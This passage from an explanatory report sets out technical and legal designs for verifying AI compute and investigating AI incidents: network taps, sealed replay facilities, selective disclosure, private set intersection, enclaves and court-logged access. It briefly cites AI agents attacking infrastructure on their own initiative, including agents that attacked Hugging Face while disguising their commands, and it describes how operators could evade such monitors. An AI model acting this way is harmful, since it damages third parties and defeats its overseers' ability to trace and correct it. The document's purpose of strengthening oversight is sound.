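6. Weeks or months later, the investigator picks some of the hashes. Lab A sends the matching plaintext to a sealed facility, which reruns the requests, rebuilds the packets and checks that they give the same hashes.

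A hash rarely covers exactly one reply. Suppose each hash covers 150 packets and each packet carries one token. If Lab A sends a 120-token reply and then a 70-token reply, the first hash covers the whole first reply and 30 tokens of the second. The next hash starts with the remaining 40. To answer a challenge about the first hash, Lab A has to produce both replies.

The number of packets per hash also affects privacy. A single token hashed in a standard wrapper would be even easier to guess than a hashed IP address, because a model's vocabulary has only about 200,000 tokens. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that a specialised chip could guess up to about seven tokens of ordinary text within a month. They recommend sending at least ten tokens together, or hashing about a hundred packets at a time.

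This design could help an innocent Lab A prove its denial, because the investigator's hashes are the kind of outside record that Zhao showed a denial needs. The investigator could demand the plaintext behind every hash from 02:13 to 02:15, instead of picking hashes at random. The facility would first check the plaintext against the hashes to make sure nothing is missing, then search it for the power company's address and the command. Both checks need much less computing power than rerunning every request.

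The result would also depend on where the agent's tools run. If they run inside the tapped cluster, the command passes through the device. If they run on a customer's computer, only the model's reply containing the command does. The reply would still show that the model wrote the command, but investigators would need the power company's records to show that somebody sent it.

### How each side checks the other

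The device handles Lab A's unencrypted traffic, so Lab A would worry that the investigator's hardware might leak it. The investigator would worry that Lab A had rigged the hashes. A chip that both sides trusted would solve this, but rival states are unlikely to agree on one. Researchers have shown that a manufacturer can hide a back door by changing only the chemical treatment of the silicon, a change that is nearly impossible to detect even with an electron microscope.

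Cankaya and colleagues instead let each side watch the other's hardware through optical splitters. A simple splitter is made of fused glass fibres that send part of the light down each branch. It contains no chip or software, and both sides can inspect it.

| Part of the device | Who has to trust it | How the other side checks it |
|---|---|---|
| The processor that calculates the hashes | The investigator | A splitter gives Lab A a copy of everything on the line to the investigator. Lab A recalculates the hashes from its own traffic and confirms that nothing else went out |
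| The unit that resends the hashes at regular times, so that their timing can't leak data | Lab A | Another splitter returns a copy to the hash processor, which confirms that Lab A changed nothing |
| The random numbers that overwrite packet labels | Neither side alone | Both sides help to choose the numbers, then watch through splitters to confirm that the device uses them |

To choose a random number, each side's machine picks a string of bits and commits to it. Both then reveal their strings and combine them, writing 1 wherever the bits differ. If Lab A picked 0110 and the investigator picked 1100, the result is 1010. Neither side can steer the result, because each committed before seeing the other's choice.

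Each side therefore needs to trust only its own processors. But all of this assumes that the tapped cables are the only way for data to leave the building. Ensuring this requires physical monitoring, which Cankaya and colleagues leave to others.

### Capturing everything and examining a little

The tap is part of a larger system that Cankaya outlines in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The paper assumes the hardest case, in which the operator and the investigator are rival states with excellent hackers, each cooperating with all of its own companies.

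Cankaya separates capturing evidence from evaluating it. The taps run all the time and should be as simple as possible, with circuits that no one can reprogram and that don't interpret the traffic. The complicated software runs only in the sealed facility, on a small sample. The operator can also supply a manifest that lists what each range of hashes contains, such as a reply to a particular request. The investigator can use the manifest to choose better samples without having to trust it, because the facility checks the entries against the plaintext.

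The facility would be inside the operator's own data centre, so that no confidential data has to leave. It would contain at least three small clusters, one trusted by the operator, one by the investigator and one by a third party, all with different hardware and software. A check would go like this:

1. The investigator sends the chosen hashes in through a one-way link.
2. The operator supplies the plaintext and the settings needed to repeat the computation.
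3. Each cluster confirms that the plaintext matches the hashes, reruns the job and screens the result against the agreed rules.
4. The clusters compare their conclusions. If they all agree, a very short answer goes to both sides. If they disagree, nothing leaves the room and an investigation begins.

Fast AI chips are too complex for either side to trust completely, but the clusters need them to rerun large models. Each cluster therefore pairs them with a small, simple computer that the cluster's owner trusts. This computer gives the chips the input but not the logged output, so a rigged chip can't copy the expected answer.

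The separation also makes cheating riskier over time. As long as the operator keeps the plaintext, investigators can examine old traffic with new software. An operator disguising a job in March 2026 would have to guess what tests investigators might run in 2028.

TEEs have a smaller role, because rival states are unlikely to trust each other's chip makers. Cankaya relies on guards and inspections instead. Monitors would record who enters the data centre and which machines they touch, watch the cabling, and measure radio and sound emissions with sensors that can send only an alarm. Inspectors would take randomly chosen optical parts to a laboratory. An operator worried about spies could insist that inspectors come from varied backgrounds and watch one another.

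The taps don't show work whose results stay inside the cluster. Cankaya suggests an optional check that fills a machine's spare memory with random data, then requests random pieces of it. A machine that had used the space for a hidden model would have to fetch the data from elsewhere. Fetching it from another server takes one or two microseconds, compared with about 0.1 microseconds from the machine's own memory. As far as Cankaya knows, nobody has yet demonstrated that a network probe can measure this difference between servers.

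### Deterring a cheat who has to stay hidden

None of these defences is perfect, and a state could probably defeat any one of them. Cankaya argues that they don't have to be perfect, because an operator that has signed an agreement wants to appear to be keeping it. Cryptographers call such a party a covert adversary, and Shavit's proposal makes the same assumption. Cheating is a bad bet when

p × L > G

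where p is the chance of detection, L is the loss from getting caught and G is the gain from cheating. Suppose a secret training run is worth $1 billion to Lab A, and getting caught would cost it $20 billion. Any chance of detection above 5% should then deter it. The chance also grows with repetition. If each secret job independently has a 5% chance of exposure, 50 jobs have a 92% chance of at least one exposure.

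The assumption of independence is weak because, as Cankaya concedes, an attacker can practise in secret on a copy of the monitoring system and use only the methods that work reliably. A method that fools the copy every time might also fool the real system every time, in which case repeating it would add little risk. Cankaya replies that the attacker would have to get past every layer at once and also make the investigator's own hardware keep producing believable hashes, because the investigator would notice if the hashes stopped.

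The argument also assumes that the operator fears the penalty. A government preparing for war might not, and a company might take the risk if no one had agreed on a serious penalty. An AI agent that attacks on its own initiative, as OpenAI's did in July 2026, may not weigh the penalties its operator would face. In that case deterrence would not stop the attack, though the taps would still hash the agent's traffic.

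### What exists and what is still on paper

No one has built the complete system. Cankaya and colleagues call their gateway conceptual. Their Python simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, roughly 1/2,500 of the capacity of one 100-gigabit cable, and large data centres have many such cables. They say the design still needs to be tested on real hardware and attacked by security specialists. Shavit's proposal is also a design, with a list of open problems.

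Many of the parts already exist. The German stock exchange uses 60 commercial devices to copy and timestamp its network traffic. Researchers at Rice University used a programmable switch to build a device that removes hidden messages from packet labels and timing at high speed. A treaty would probably need a version with fixed circuits, which Cankaya says nobody has made.

The sealed facility has a precedent in nuclear arms control. CIVET analyses radiation measurements from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed, so they learn nothing else about its design. But CIVET does one narrow job on simple hardware, and it is far more complicated to rerun a large AI model on three different clusters and get the same answer from each.

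### Other ways to catch hidden work

Baker and colleagues, in a RAND working paper based partly on 18 expert interviews, divide verification into four tasks. Investigators have to check that declared work really happened as described, that it followed the rules, that declared clusters did no undeclared work, and that no undeclared clusters exist. The paper describes six layers of evidence for these tasks:

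- security features built into AI chips
- network taps
- sensors, such as power meters
- programmes for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence agencies

The Secure Gateway Device is a kind of network tap and supplies evidence for the first and third tasks. Baker and colleagues' own version places taps inside the cluster, between servers or even between individual chips, where they would capture more of the computation but produce far more data. At 100 gigabytes a second, one tap would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only samples. Tapping the links between chips would also mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the data centre. Taps at the edge of the cluster are much easier to install but capture less of the computation.

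Cankaya and colleagues credit *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack and others, 2025) with introducing "digital perimeters", boundaries at which an operator commits to all of a cluster's traffic, and say that their gateway builds directly on such work. Harack's 2026 proposal, in which both sides check commitments in a neutral data centre, also separates capture from evaluation.

Baker and colleagues think states could eventually make all six layers work, but expect cheats to be able to get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. Interviews and whistleblower programmes could start much sooner, and a domestic regulator could use both at Lab A now. They work best against schemes that need many accomplices. If an engineer testified that the company ran an unlogged test system on 3 March, the regulator would have good reason to search for it.

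### Clusters and cables outside the taps

Lab A could pass every check on its declared cluster and still have run the 02:14 agent in another building. Cankaya and colleagues do not cover undeclared clusters. This gap is serious because, as Baker and colleagues reason, a cheater will exploit whichever of the four tasks investigators do worst.

The main remedy is to track the chips. Both Shavit and Baker et al. point out that investigators could follow chips from manufacture onwards and inspect random samples to confirm where they are. Few companies make advanced AI chips, which makes tracking easier, but by 2023 they had already sold hundreds of thousands without tracking. Several operators could also secretly pool a few chips each for one run. To address this, Shavit proposes sampling from the world's whole stock as if one operator owned it. For ten million chips and a run of about 10<sup>25</sup>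 operations, this would take about 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

Chip tracking would help against a large secret cluster but probably not in the Lab A case. One server might be enough to run the agent behind the 02:14 command, and these proposals are deliberately designed not to cover small amounts of hardware. Investigators would have to rely on ordinary evidence, such as the power company's network records, Lab A's purchase records and testimony from its staff.

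The gateway would also hash traffic on the cables between Lab A's own data centres, because it treats another Lab A site as part of the outside world. But Cankaya and colleagues designed it around replies to customers, which a replay can explain. Data centres also exchange saved models, training data, software and backups, and a training run spread over two sites would send huge quantities of intermediate results between them.

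Cankaya suggests drawing the boundary around everything that takes part in a training run, or tapping the internal networks and keeping only random samples. A wider boundary puts the cable between sites inside it, so someone has to guard the cable's whole length. Cankaya lists two open questions: what mix of traffic actually crosses a data centre's edge, and how much of that traffic a replay could explain.

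### When an honest replay doesn't match

If rounding changes even one token in an honest replay, the rebuilt packets will not match the hash. An honest Lab A could prove that it kept the original packets but might not be able to prove that the declared model produced them.

Investigators could accept small differences, as Karvonen and colleagues do, but a dishonest operator could use that tolerance to hide information in ordinary replies. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that, in the worst case, a cluster of 200,000 accelerators could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to send out a one-terabyte model in under three days. They consider this by far the largest remaining gap in the design.

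Their answer is to make replays exact. Cankaya argues that this is possible if the operator avoids a few unpredictable ways of ordering its calculations and records five things:

- the type of chip
- the exact weights
- how it divided the model among the chips
- the software versions
- how many requests the chips processed together at each step

Only the last of these changes from moment to moment. Investigators could then rerun the job on the same type of chip, or use software that imitates the chip's rounding.

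Cankaya has demonstrated such software on a model with four billion parameters, but hasn't optimised it for speed. An expert whom Baker and colleagues interviewed warned that imitating AI chips costs about 10,000 times as much as running them and would be practical only at very small scales. Rerunning on identical hardware therefore looks more realistic for a frontier model, so the facility would need the same type of chips as the operator.

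### Telling faults from fraud

Suppose the facility opens every hash from 02:14 and one doesn't match. Lab A says that a disk failed, but a company that had deleted the traffic would say the same. Hardware failures are common enough in large clusters to make the explanation plausible. Cankaya and colleagues use failures during the training of Meta's Llama 3 to estimate that a cluster of 200,000 accelerators has about 96 unexpected hardware failures a day.

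Deterrence fails if investigators accept such excuses too readily, because a cheat can then blame every discrepancy on a fault. But honest operators will abandon the agreement if investigators treat every error as a violation. Cankaya cites the mistaken intelligence about Iraq's weapons of mass destruction as a warning against escalating on ambiguous technical evidence.

The kind of mismatch can help investigators work out its cause. Cankaya treats missing plaintext, or plaintext that doesn't match its hash, as a failed challenge, because the operator was responsible for storing it correctly. A replay that gives a different result is more ambiguous, because the operator may have lied about the job or its settings, or the equipment may have failed. If the clusters in the facility produce different results, any of their owners may be at fault. The investigator could also be cheating, since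 each deliberate fault can leak one bit of the operator's data. The two sides therefore need to agree on how many faults they will tolerate.

Cankaya calls for the parties to test the system beforehand to learn which false alarms it normally produces. They should also agree on a series of steps, each requiring more disclosure than the last, that reliably ends in a finding of either error or malice. The working paper doesn't specify the steps, but Baker and colleagues list possible responses in order of severity. The right-hand column applies these responses to Lab A.

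| Response | Example at Lab A |
|---|---|
| Ask for clarification | Lab A supplies the disk's error log and any backup of the missing traffic |
| Investigate the specific problem | The facility opens the hashes on either side of the gap, and inspectors examine the failed disk |
| Use more intrusive checks on a small area | Inspectors examine the servers that handled the traffic and interview the staff on duty |
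| Demand a temporary pause | Lab A shuts down that part of the cluster |
| Impose a partial penalty | Lab A pays a fine or loses some of its privileges under the agreement |

These steps work better when there is more evidence to disclose. If the only copy of the 02:14 traffic is gone, Lab A can't clear itself by being more open. Keeping two copies in separate places would make accidental loss rare, and claims of it less believable. The parties could also agree in advance that an operator bears the consequences of losing data above a certain rate, whatever the cause. That would sometimes punish an unlucky company, but it would remove the advantage of destroying evidence and calling it an accident.

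Even proof of a violation may not show who was responsible. A rival government would want to know whether Lab A acted alone or on its own government's orders. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring cloud companies and host governments to report violations they could reasonably be expected to notice. If Lab A's government reported the 02:14 attack promptly, that would suggest the company or its customer was to blame. If that government had good access to the evidence but did not report the attack, its rival would have grounds to suspect it was involved.

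## Answering investigators without handing over customers' data

Investigators of the 02:14 command need only a few of the billion records that Lab A wrote that day, but someone has to search all of the records to find them. In a copyright case against OpenAI, a US court recently had to decide whether OpenAI or the plaintiffs should do such a search.

### The New York Times v. OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied its articles to build ChatGPT. The Times and other publishers wanted ChatGPT's logs, partly to see how it used their work. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep all output logs it would otherwise delete. She and District Judge Sidney Stein refused OpenAI's requests to undo the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*.

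OpenAI normally removes a chat from its systems within 30 days after the user deletes it, so the order required it to keep chats that users had deleted. OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025) says the order applied to consumer accounts and to businesses using the API on ordinary terms. It did not affect customers with zero-retention terms, because OpenAI had never stored their prompts.

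The *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) ended OpenAI's duty to keep new chats on 26 September 2025. OpenAI still had to keep what it had already preserved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reports that it also had to keep preserving the outputs of certain agreed accounts.

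The two sides also fought over how many chats the publishers could see. The publishers first demanded 1.4 billion, according to OpenAI's *Reporting the facts about the New York Times’ lawsuit*, and the dispute later narrowed to a sample of 20 million. OpenAI then proposed to search the sample itself and hand over only the chats that involved the publishers' work, but Judge Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. On 5 January 2026 Judge Stein upheld her decision, finding that she had given enough weight to privacy, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026).

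OpenAI masked names and other personal details in the sample and restricted copying and printing. Masking is imperfect because what people write can still identify them. In 2006 AOL released about 20 million searches by some 650,000 users, with numbers in place of names. New York Times reporters soon traced one number to a woman in Georgia.

OpenAI's proposal would have exposed far fewer people, but the publishers had no way to check its search. The New York Times' *NYT Motion for Sanctions v. OpenAI July 9 2026* (2026) alleges that OpenAI deleted or compressed billions of chats so that nobody could search them, replaced millions of the logs the publishers had requested, and redacted the sample so heavily that it was "unusable". The publishers also say that OpenAI hid its ability to search its data for news articles, according to Crane-Newman's *Newspaper groups seek ‘serious sanctions’ against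 OpenAI* in the New York Daily News, one of the plaintiffs. OpenAI calls the allegations "blatantly false". In August it asked the judge to reject sanctions that could stop it from relying on the sample, according to Moreno's *OpenAI Fights Sanctions Bid In News Copyright MDL* (2026).

The sample matters to OpenAI because its expert found only 24 verbatim reproductions in the 20 million chats, according to PayAuthors' *OpenAI opposes the news publishers' summary-judgment motion* (2026). If that is right, the publishers received about 830,000 chats for each one that contained a copied passage. But they also wanted to study things a search for copied text would miss, such as how often ChatGPT attributed false statements to a newspaper. On 2 November 2026 the parties were still waiting for a ruling on whether the copying was lawful, according to Rijo's *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government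 included, against New York Times* (2026).

A witnessed log would have settled part of this dispute. The publishers could have picked random record numbers and demanded those chats. A substituted chat would have failed its inclusion proof, and a deleted chat would have left a record number for which OpenAI had no chat to produce. But protecting the people whose chats the publishers picked would also have required a way for the publishers to get answers without receiving the chats.

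### Opening one record, or part of it

The most direct method is to open one record. Lab A gives the investigator the record, its salt and an inclusion proof, and the investigator checks them against a tree head from a witness. This exposes the whole record but no others. The Go programming language uses the same kind of proof, without salts, to check that a software library matches the entry in a public log.

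One record can still contain more than an investigator needs. Lab A can open some fields and hide others if it has made a separate commitment to each field. It could then give different audiences different views of the 02:14 record:

| Field | Power company | Court |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Open | Open |
| Tool call, target and result | Open | Open |
| Account pseudonym | Hidden | Open |
| Customer's prompt and model's reply | Hidden | Open |
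| Human approval | Hidden | Open |

Reilly (2026), in *Verifiable AI Governance and Data Privacy Records*, gives a construction for this. The document is an individual proposal that the IETF has not endorsed. It covers registers of AI systems and deliberately excludes logs of single requests, but Lab A could borrow the method. For a field with the name n, the salt s and the value v, the commitment is:

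c = H(n || 0 || s || 0 || v)

Each 0 is a one-byte separator. Including the name stops Lab A from presenting the "yes" in "tool call succeeded: yes" as the answer to "customer approved". The commitments form a small Merkle tree, whose root goes into the log.

The draft sets a minimum length for salts but not a fixed one. Lab A should use a fixed length, because otherwise it might be able to move the boundary between salt and value and open the same commitment in two ways.

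The recipient makes four checks:

1. Hash each name, salt and value to get the field's commitment.
2. Follow the hashes from that commitment to the record's root.
3. Confirm that this root is the one in the logged record.
4. Confirm that the log includes the record.

Reilly warns that a recipient who skips the last check learns only that somebody signed a value. Lab A's signature also covers the recipient's name, so a leaked copy identifies the party that received it. A leaker could pass on the text without the signature, but readers would then have no proof that it was genuine.

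SD-JWT, the credential format defined in RFC 9901, works in much the same way. The EU selected it as one of the formats for its digital identity wallets. The issuer's signature and the salted hashes stay the same each time the holder presents the credential, so two shops that compare them can tell that they served the same person.

BBS signatures, named after the cryptographers Boneh, Boyen and Shacham, avoid this. The issuer makes one short signature over all the fields. The holder never shows it, but produces a fresh zero-knowledge proof of having a valid signature on a list that includes the revealed values. Two such proofs look unrelated unless the revealed values connect them. Older Intel SGX processors used closely related signatures to prove that they were genuine without identifying the particular chip. Unlinkability matters less to Lab A, because an inclusion proof gives the record's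 position in the log, which identifies the record anyway.

Hidden fields still reveal a little, because the recipient can see how many there are and usually what they are called. The presence of a field named "safety filter override" is informative even if its value is hidden. Lab A can avoid this by giving every record the same set of fields and filling the unused ones with a blank value.

### Matching two lists in private

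Somebody has to find the right record before anyone can open it. The power company may have a list of network addresses used in the attack and hashes of the files the intruder left behind. It may not want to show Lab A this list because doing so would reveal what its security team has detected. Lab A can't publish every address and file in its log either.

Private set intersection finds the items two lists share without revealing the rest. In one common version, the two sides agree on a large prime number and, throughout their arithmetic, keep only the remainder after dividing each result by it. Each side chooses a secret exponent, a for the investigator and b for Lab A.

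1. The investigator turns each item into a number x by hashing it, and sends x<sup>a</sup>.
2. Lab A raises each number it receives to the power b and returns the result.
3. Lab A also hashes every item in its log to a number y and sends y<sup>b</sup>.
4. The investigator raises Lab A's numbers to the power a and looks for matches.

An item on both lists ends up as the same number, because (x<sup>a</sup>)<sup>b</sup> equals (x<sup>b</sup>)<sup>a</sup>. In a toy example with the prime 23, a is 3 and b is 5. The investigator masks an address that hashes to 4 as 18, and Lab A turns 18 into 3. If the address is also in Lab A's log, Lab A masks it as 12, and the investigator turns 12 into 3. An address in the log that hashes to 9 ends up as 6, so it doesn't match. Real systems use groups so large that nobody can feasibly work out the secret exponents.

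The investigator learns which items on its list are in the log and about how many items the log contains. Lab A learns the length of the investigator's list. Google's Password Checkup, released in 2019, uses this kind of masking to tell people whether their login details are among more than four billion leaked ones. The browser also reveals a short piece of a hash, so Google's server has to check only a small part of its collection.

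Both sides of an investigation might cheat, unlike people checking their own passwords, who have no reason to lie about them. The protocol accepts any list, so Lab A could leave out the culprit's address, and an investigator could submit every possible IPv4 address to learn which ones are in the log. A regulator could prevent such a search by inspecting the investigator's list, limiting its length and signing it. Lab A's side of the protocol has to run in a program that the investigator can verify and that reads directly from the committed log, so that Lab A can't leave anything out.

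Matching also works only for exact copies. An attacker who changes one byte of a file gives it a new hash, and an agent that writes new tools for each target may never produce the same file twice.

### Running agreed code where neither side can look

Lab A and the investigator can instead agree on a search program and run it in a trusted execution environment, also called an enclave. A search would go like this:

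1. The investigator writes the program. Lab A reads the code to make sure that it returns only the agreed answer.
2. Both sides build the program and note its hash.
3. The program starts in the enclave and sends each side an attestation with a fresh public key.
4. Each side checks the attestation and encrypts its data with that key. Lab A supplies its records, and the investigator supplies its list.
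5. The program rebuilds the Merkle tree from Lab A's records and compares the root with a witnessed tree head.
6. It runs the search and signs the answer.

The comparison in step 5 keeps Lab A from removing an awkward record before the search. With a similar procedure, OpenAI could have searched its own sample and proved to the publishers that it had left nothing out. Both sides would still have had to agree on what to look for.

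Harack describes a demonstration by the non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic. They showed how parties could inspect code together and then run it on several organisations' private data without revealing any organisation's data to the others. He argues that this approach could work at scale today. He also notes that human inspectors may remember whatever they see, whereas code can be designed to keep and transmit only what the task requires. The demonstration is good evidence that willing partners can do this, but weaker evidence about an incident in which one partner owns the hardware and has a motive to cheat.

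Since 2017, the messaging service Signal has used enclaves for a narrower task, finding which phone numbers in a user's address book belong to Signal users. The app sends the numbers to an enclave, which returns the matches.

The answer can leak data. A dishonest investigator could hide code in the program that encodes a hospital's patient notes in what looks like a list of record numbers, so Lab A should review the program and limit the length of its answer. Lab A might also learn about the secret list by watching which parts of memory the program reads, unless the program reads every record the same way whether or not it matches. The hardware attacks on TEEs apply here too, so a neutral party should host the machine.

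A search program can also find only what its programmers thought to look for. Wijk and colleagues formed their view of why agents attacked Hugging Face by examining the agents' written reasoning. A language model in the enclave could summarize such text, but nobody could check the summary without reading at least some of the text.

### Proving a fact without opening anything

Lab A can avoid relying on special hardware by giving a zero-knowledge proof. It might prove that "of the records under these tree heads from 02:13 to 02:16, exactly two contain a tool call to an address on this list." The proof shows that Lab A knows a full set of records that hashes to the witnessed roots, and that exactly two of those records match. The investigator learns nothing else about the records. Lab A can then open the two that match.

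Google announced in 2025 that its Wallet app would use such proofs to confirm a person's age from an official credential without revealing the birth date. A proof about Lab A's log uses the same principle but covers far more data, because it has to account for all of the roughly 2.1 million records in the three minutes. It is still a simpler kind of proof than one about a language model's output, because it involves only hashing and comparison.

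Lab A has to know the question, so a basic proof of this kind doesn't keep the investigator's list secret. The statement also has to be exact. If Lab A's agent had disguised its commands, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did, the lab could truthfully prove that no record contains the text of the intrusion command, even though the agent had carried out the intrusion. The investigator should ask about things that are harder to disguise, such as the time, the target and the amount of data sent.

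### The Lab A case from complaint to answer

An investigation can combine these methods. The details below are invented.

At 11:00 on 3 March, the power company reports the attack. A regulator collects the countersigned tree heads for 02:12 to 02:18 from the witnesses and orders Lab A to stop deleting text, salts and keys from that period. The regulator can use the tree heads to detect later changes to the records, but not to recover text or salts that Lab A has deleted.

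The power company first asks for every request that used the suspicious network address that day. Lab A objects that hundreds of its customers share the address. The two companies agree to search only for tool calls made between 02:13 and 02:16 to any of the power company's 16 addresses. The search covers three minutes because their clocks may not match.

An agreed program searches Lab A's records in an enclave at a neutral data centre. It confirms that the lab has supplied all 2.1 million records and finds two matches, numbers 93,140,254 and 93,414,352.

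Lab A discloses the time, target, command and result of both records to the power company. It discloses the account pseudonym only to the regulator, who sees that both records came from the same account.

The power company checks the proofs by recalculating the commitments and following the hashes up to a tree head that it obtained from a witness, not from Lab A. Everything matches, so the records existed in this form within about a minute of the attack.

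**Comparing with outside evidence.** Lab A has records from 02:14:07 and 02:14:31. The power company's firewall shows three connections, at 02:14:09, 02:14:20 and 02:14:33. If the firewall's clock is two seconds ahead of Lab A's, the first and last connections match the two records, but Lab A has no record of the middle one.

Lab A may have lost or deleted a record, or somebody else behind the shared address may have made the connection. Or the 02:14:07 command may have started a script that connected again by itself. The regulator approves a second query, limited to 30 seconds of the operating system's log on the machine that ran the command. That log shows such a script opening a connection at 02:14:18, which is 02:14:20 by the power company's clock.

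The investigators can now trace the commands to one customer account at Lab A. They don't yet know who was using it, because someone could have stolen the login. To find out, the regulator has to get the customer's name from the restricted file, then question the customer and examine the login records. Apart from this customer and anyone else active on that machine in those 30 seconds, no customer's activity has reached a human investigator.

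### "None of our accounts did this"

If the search had found nothing, Lab A would want to prove that the log contained no matching record. An ordinary log can't prove this efficiently, because its tree keeps records in order of arrival and a matching one could be anywhere.

Lab A can solve this by adding a sorted index to each tree head. Suppose the power company asks about 203.0.113.40. Lab A reveals two entries in its index of targets, 203.0.113.22 at position 5,017 and 203.0.113.97 at position 5,018. Because the index is sorted and these entries are adjacent, 203.0.113.40 can't be in it. Two inclusion proofs are enough to prove this, however long the index is.

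Each answer also exposes two addresses that other customers' agents contacted. DNSSEC, which protects the internet's system of domain names, had the same problem. Anyone could list all the names in a protected domain by asking about one missing name after another. A later version sorted hashes of the names instead, but attackers could still discover names by hashing many guesses and comparing the results.

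CONIKS, a 2015 design for directories of encryption keys, chooses each entry's position with a verifiable random function, a keyed hash that only the directory's operator can calculate but anyone can check. Lab A could position target addresses in its index the same way. The investigator would see that the position for 203.0.113.40 is empty, and the neighbouring positions would reveal nothing useful about other addresses.

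The index could omit an entry, so somebody has to confirm that it contains every target in the log, either by rebuilding it in an enclave or by checking a zero-knowledge proof from Lab A. The result then shows that no committed record from those three minutes has a tool call to these 16 addresses. It doesn't show that none of Lab A's accounts were involved, because the commands may have come from a test system that never wrote to the log, or the tools may have run on a customer's computer. The agent may also have worked through a hijacked machine, in which case Lab A's log would list that machine's address as the target instead of the power company's addresses.

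The value of a proof of absence therefore depends on how complete the log is and what question it answers. If a network tap outside Lab A's control had hashed everything that left the cluster, Lab A could extend the same proof to that traffic.

### Who may ask

Cryptography can enforce a limit on a query, but someone with legal authority has to set that limit. In the United States, where most of the large AI companies are based, the Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally bars the services it covers from giving the contents of messages to private litigants, and usually requires the government to get a warrant for them. It is an open question whether the Act covers conversations with an AI model.

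The question came up in lawsuits over a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, in February 2026, in which the attacker killed eight people. OpenAI had closed the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June, but the attacker opened another. The plaintiffs say the company should have alerted the police. OpenAI asked a California court to keep the chats secret, citing the Act, the Canadian police investigation and privacy considerations in British Columbia.

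Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected all three arguments on 3 December, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She allowed OpenAI to hide a name and instructions for making weapons. Global News' *OpenAI loses bid to keep Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT logs secret* quotes her finding that OpenAI had "not shown the Stored Communications Act applies to ChatGPT". Another company could still make a stronger case that the Act applies.

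The ruling also shows that selective disclosure can't stop a court from publishing what Lab A gives it. If Lab A expects publication, it has a good reason to open single fields instead of whole conversations from the start.

Investigators have little reason to limit their requests because, as Reilly notes, asking for one more field takes them almost no effort, while the burden falls on the organisation that answers. It would be sensible to have the investigator draft the query, a judge or regulator who isn't running the investigation approve it, and Lab A's software block any query without that approval. Lab A should be able to object before it answers, and customers should be told about the search once telling them can no longer help a suspect.

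### How a series of harmless answers can identify someone

Even narrow answers can identify a request when combined. If an investigator may ask only yes-or-no questions about the 694,000 requests from 02:14, each well-chosen question halves the number of candidates, so 20 questions are enough to single out any one request.

Two totals can also reveal a fact that neither reveals alone. If 14 accounts sent commands to energy companies in March, and the total is 13 without a certain hospital's account, then the hospital sent such commands. In 2003, cryptographers Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim proved more generally that somebody who gets sufficiently accurate answers to enough questions about a database can reconstruct nearly all of it.

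Differential privacy, the standard way to protect people's data in statistics, adds random noise to each answer so that including or leaving out any one person hardly changes the result. It would suit a regulator who wants to know how often agents contact power companies, but not an investigator searching for the 02:14 command, because the noise hides individual records.

For an incident, Lab A has to rely on limits on queries. The regulator can set a maximum number of queries and approve related ones as a group, after examining what they would reveal together. The regulator also needs one shared list of all queries about the incident. Otherwise, the power company and its insurer could each ask half of the questions and combine the answers.

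### Publishing proof of each access

The public has to trust that officials follow these rules in secret. Frankle and colleagues (2018) designed a system called AUDIT for a similar problem, secret court orders for electronic surveillance in the United States. It would work as follows in the Lab A case:

1. A judge approves the query and posts a commitment to the order on a public append-only log, with the date on which the order should become public.
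2. The investigator posts a commitment to the request that it sends to Lab A.
3. Lab A checks the order, answers the request and posts a commitment to its response.
4. The parties publish zero-knowledge proofs that these steps are consistent, for example that the request didn't go beyond the order.
5. When the date arrives, the judge opens the commitment. If the judge doesn't, anyone can see that an order is overdue.

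Courts can also use joint encrypted calculation to publish totals, such as the number of accounts searched in a year, without revealing individual orders to one another. AUDIT was a research prototype tested on computers but not in working courts.

The public entries can reveal an investigation. If the only new entry in a week appeared an hour after the attack on the power company, the attacker could guess what the entry was about. Posting at fixed times and adding dummy entries would hide the connection. Reilly recommends similar measures for public registers.

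A more basic problem is that Lab A and an agency could agree to skip the public log altogether. In *Abuse Resistant Law Enforcement Access Systems* (2021), Green, Kaptchuk and Van Laer tried to make such secret access technically impossible by making decryption depend on a publicly logged warrant. They found practical tools for communications sent after a warrant takes effect, but access to older communications required much stronger cryptography, and investigators of an incident nearly always want older records.

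Lab A could approximate the protection by splitting the key to its stored text among itself, a regulator and an independent trustee, so that opening a record takes any two of them. The trustee would take part only after seeing the order in the public log. Lab A and the regulator could still open records without the trustee, so a stricter version would require all three. But the model has to read each prompt to answer it, and nobody outside Lab A can be sure it didn't keep another copy then.

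### Erasing a record from a permanent log

Customers may have a legal right to make Lab A delete their data, but removing an entry from an append-only log breaks the log's proofs. The usual solution is to store the text encrypted outside the log and destroy the key when the data must be deleted. This makes the text unreadable, even on backup tapes that haven't been wiped.

Lab A also has to destroy the salt, or anyone who obtained it could test guesses against the commitment. Lab A could derive the key and salt for each record from one secret per customer. Destroying that secret would erase everything about the customer at once, but Lab A couldn't erase just one conversation this way. To do that, it would need a separate secret for every record, which at 32 bytes each comes to 32 gigabytes a day.

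Reilly adds an erasure record that lists which fields the operator erased, when and why, without naming the person who asked. The old commitment stays in the tree, so every proof still works. An investigator can then tell a documented erasure from a record that has disappeared.

Reilly acknowledges that anyone who received the text before the erasure still has it. Nobody can test guesses at an erased value without the salt, as the draft states, so guessing remains a danger only if a copy of the salt survives. The draft's warning elsewhere that people can go on guessing a value with few possibilities after its erasure therefore seems too pessimistic. However, outsiders can't verify that Lab A has destroyed every copy of the salt.

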